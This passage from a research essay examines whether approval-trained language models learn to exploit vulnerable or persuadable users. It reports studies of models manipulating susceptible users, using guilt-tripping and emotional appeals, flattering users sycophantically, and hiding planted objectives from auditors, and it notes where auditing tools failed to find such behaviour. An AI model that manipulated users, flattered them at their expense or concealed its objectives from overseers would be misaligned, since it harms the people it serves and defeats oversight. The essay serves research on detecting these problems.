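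The caution seems to come from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted susceptible therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size targeted them little or not at all. So an assistant that behaves well towards a vulnerable user may still represent that the user is vulnerable.

A needy tone is also evidence about what the user wants to hear. In the advice setting, the more a model tended to adopt users' opinions before the training, the more it targeted susceptible users afterward (rank correlation 0.87). In the therapy setting, the same measure predicted little. This suggests that models in the advice setting were using a representation of the answer the user preferred, which needn't include how easily the user could be misled. Model size could explain part of the correlation, since larger models in that setting also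 exploited users more.

These results also come from simulated approval, and the ratings agreed poorly with those from a second model. An assistant could gain approval without encouraging anything dangerous, for example by asking the user questions, which raised ratings in both the therapy and advice settings.

### Persuaders who know the weakness

A model may also exploit a weakness without any training on approval. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade a target, played by GPT-4o, in pursuit of a goal such as selling something. The target had one of five personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. In some conversations, the persuader received a description of the target's vulnerabilities. Another model scored the persuader's use of each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to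 2 (clearly present).

Persuaders used more of these tactics when they had the description, even when the goal itself was harmless.

| Persuader and tactic, with a harmless goal | Without the description | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

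The models also adapted to the type of weakness. When pursuing a harmful goal, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals when the target was emotionally sensitive and 1.12 when the target was resilient. A single estimate of how weak the target is would not explain why the tactic suited the target's personality. This is therefore better evidence than the approval experiments that models use specific information about persuadability. But the persuader's instructions included that information, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have inferred it from the target's messages.

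This persuasion study also rated success on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o scored 4.08 with emotionally sensitive targets and 2.76 with resilient ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of the four persuaders, but it was also the judge.

Simulated targets may make manipulation look more common than it is with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested real participants discussing public policy with a model and found manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when it had explicit instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% without them. Conversations with artificial participants contained more of these cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most frequent, but people exposed to them were less likely to change their minds as the model intended. So the number of manipulative tactics a model uses is a poor measure of how well it has identified a person's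 weaknesses.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers can test whether interpretability could expose such behaviour by training a model to show it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four teams that didn't know the objective discovered it.

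That success shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but not that ordinary training on approval would produce a similar one or represent it in the same way. Planting an objective can also create the representation that auditors later find. If researchers train a model on documents that list raters' mistakes, and the model then has a feature for "things raters wrongly reward", the feature may have come from those documents. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings would not have seen such a list, and might instead learn many unrelated habits that happen to please people.

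Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or invented documents about the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool, which had the audited model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

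In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or changed the model's activations helped the agent find this behaviour. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the users the model wrote said they worked at Anthropic.

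This failure is weaker evidence against interpretability than it seems. The sparse autoencoder tool took its activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of them came from an Anthropic researcher, a feature for such users might never have been active. An auditor would have to examine an assistant's activations while it talks to persuadable people to find out whether it treats them differently.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, since narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model. The assistants trained on approval would be useful intermediate test cases, because researchers chose who would reward bad advice but the assistants found the strategy through training.

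### Approval from real people

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

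OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Greater user approval would normally be evidence of a better assistant, but here it contributed to the release of a worse one.

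Controlled experiments show the same conflict between what people approve of and what is in their interest more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

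The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

| Effect of a supportive reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
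| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the adviser. Training on these ratings would favour the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

Calling this a loss for the participants requires a normative assumption. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides one. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more justified may have been right. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

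Demographics and personality had little influence on the effects, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. If flattery earns approval from nearly everyone, training can make an assistant flatter everyone, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, with less need for it to learn who is persuadable. In the 2% experiment, by contrast, encouraging everyone would have earned poor ratings from the other 98%.

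Training on real approval can also produce habits that have nothing to do with the user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training a model on users' "Love" reactions raised the share of its replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. Messages with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" had often received these reactions, so the model could gain approval by copying such phrases.

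Vulnerable users are still common enough to matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. They also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements, or the fit between their actions and values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

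Sharma and colleagues consider two explanations for a user's thumbs-up. It may reflect a bias toward something that feels good briefly and harms the user later, or a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and then regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Such regret can help distinguish the two explanations, but training on the thumbs-up alone leaves it out.

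### Separating persuadability from what a user wants

The approval experiments can't show that an assistant represents persuadability separately from the user's aims, because the two varied together. Susceptible therapy users wanted support for a harmful habit and rewarded the assistant for giving it. In the version by Eshuijs and colleagues, the simulated rater's instructions could describe a user who wants to drink and is looking for an excuse, while the notes on other users suggested they were open to changing. A difference in means between these groups would combine the users' aims with their susceptibility. It might also reflect the shared axis of intent and trust found in other models' representations of their users.

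Persuadability may not be a single property of a person either. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that whether people complied depended on how a request was framed, such as with an appeal to authority or urgency, even when the task was comparable. The man with insomnia might believe anyone who sounds like a doctor but ignore a countdown timer. A feature that represented him as "easily persuaded" would wrongly predict that the timer would work on him. A more accurate model would combine information about him with information about the message, and a probe trained only to detect the type of user might miss that combination.

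Persuasion probes can also respond to pleasantness. In a conversation where someone refused to donate to charity, the score from a probe trained by Jaipersaud and colleagues correctly dropped at the refusal, but rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. This would be a serious problem in an assistant trained on approval, because friendliness and successful manipulation can both get a thumbs-up.

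A better experiment would vary the user's aim and persuadability independently and make approval depend on both. Some simulated users would want to sleep, and others would want to stay awake for a night shift. Within each group, half would approve of any confident claim, and half would approve only of claims with evidence. A single number would then not be enough to choose the best reply, because the best advice would depend on the user's aim, and the best way to support it would depend on their persuadability.

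Steering the trained assistant along its persuadability direction should then make it offer evidence instead of just sounding confident, while still giving advice about sleep. For comparison, the researchers could train a second assistant on data where liking red is the only clue that a person accepts confident claims. If its supposed persuadability direction responds to a sceptic who likes red, the direction represents a clue to approval rather than how easy the person is to mislead.
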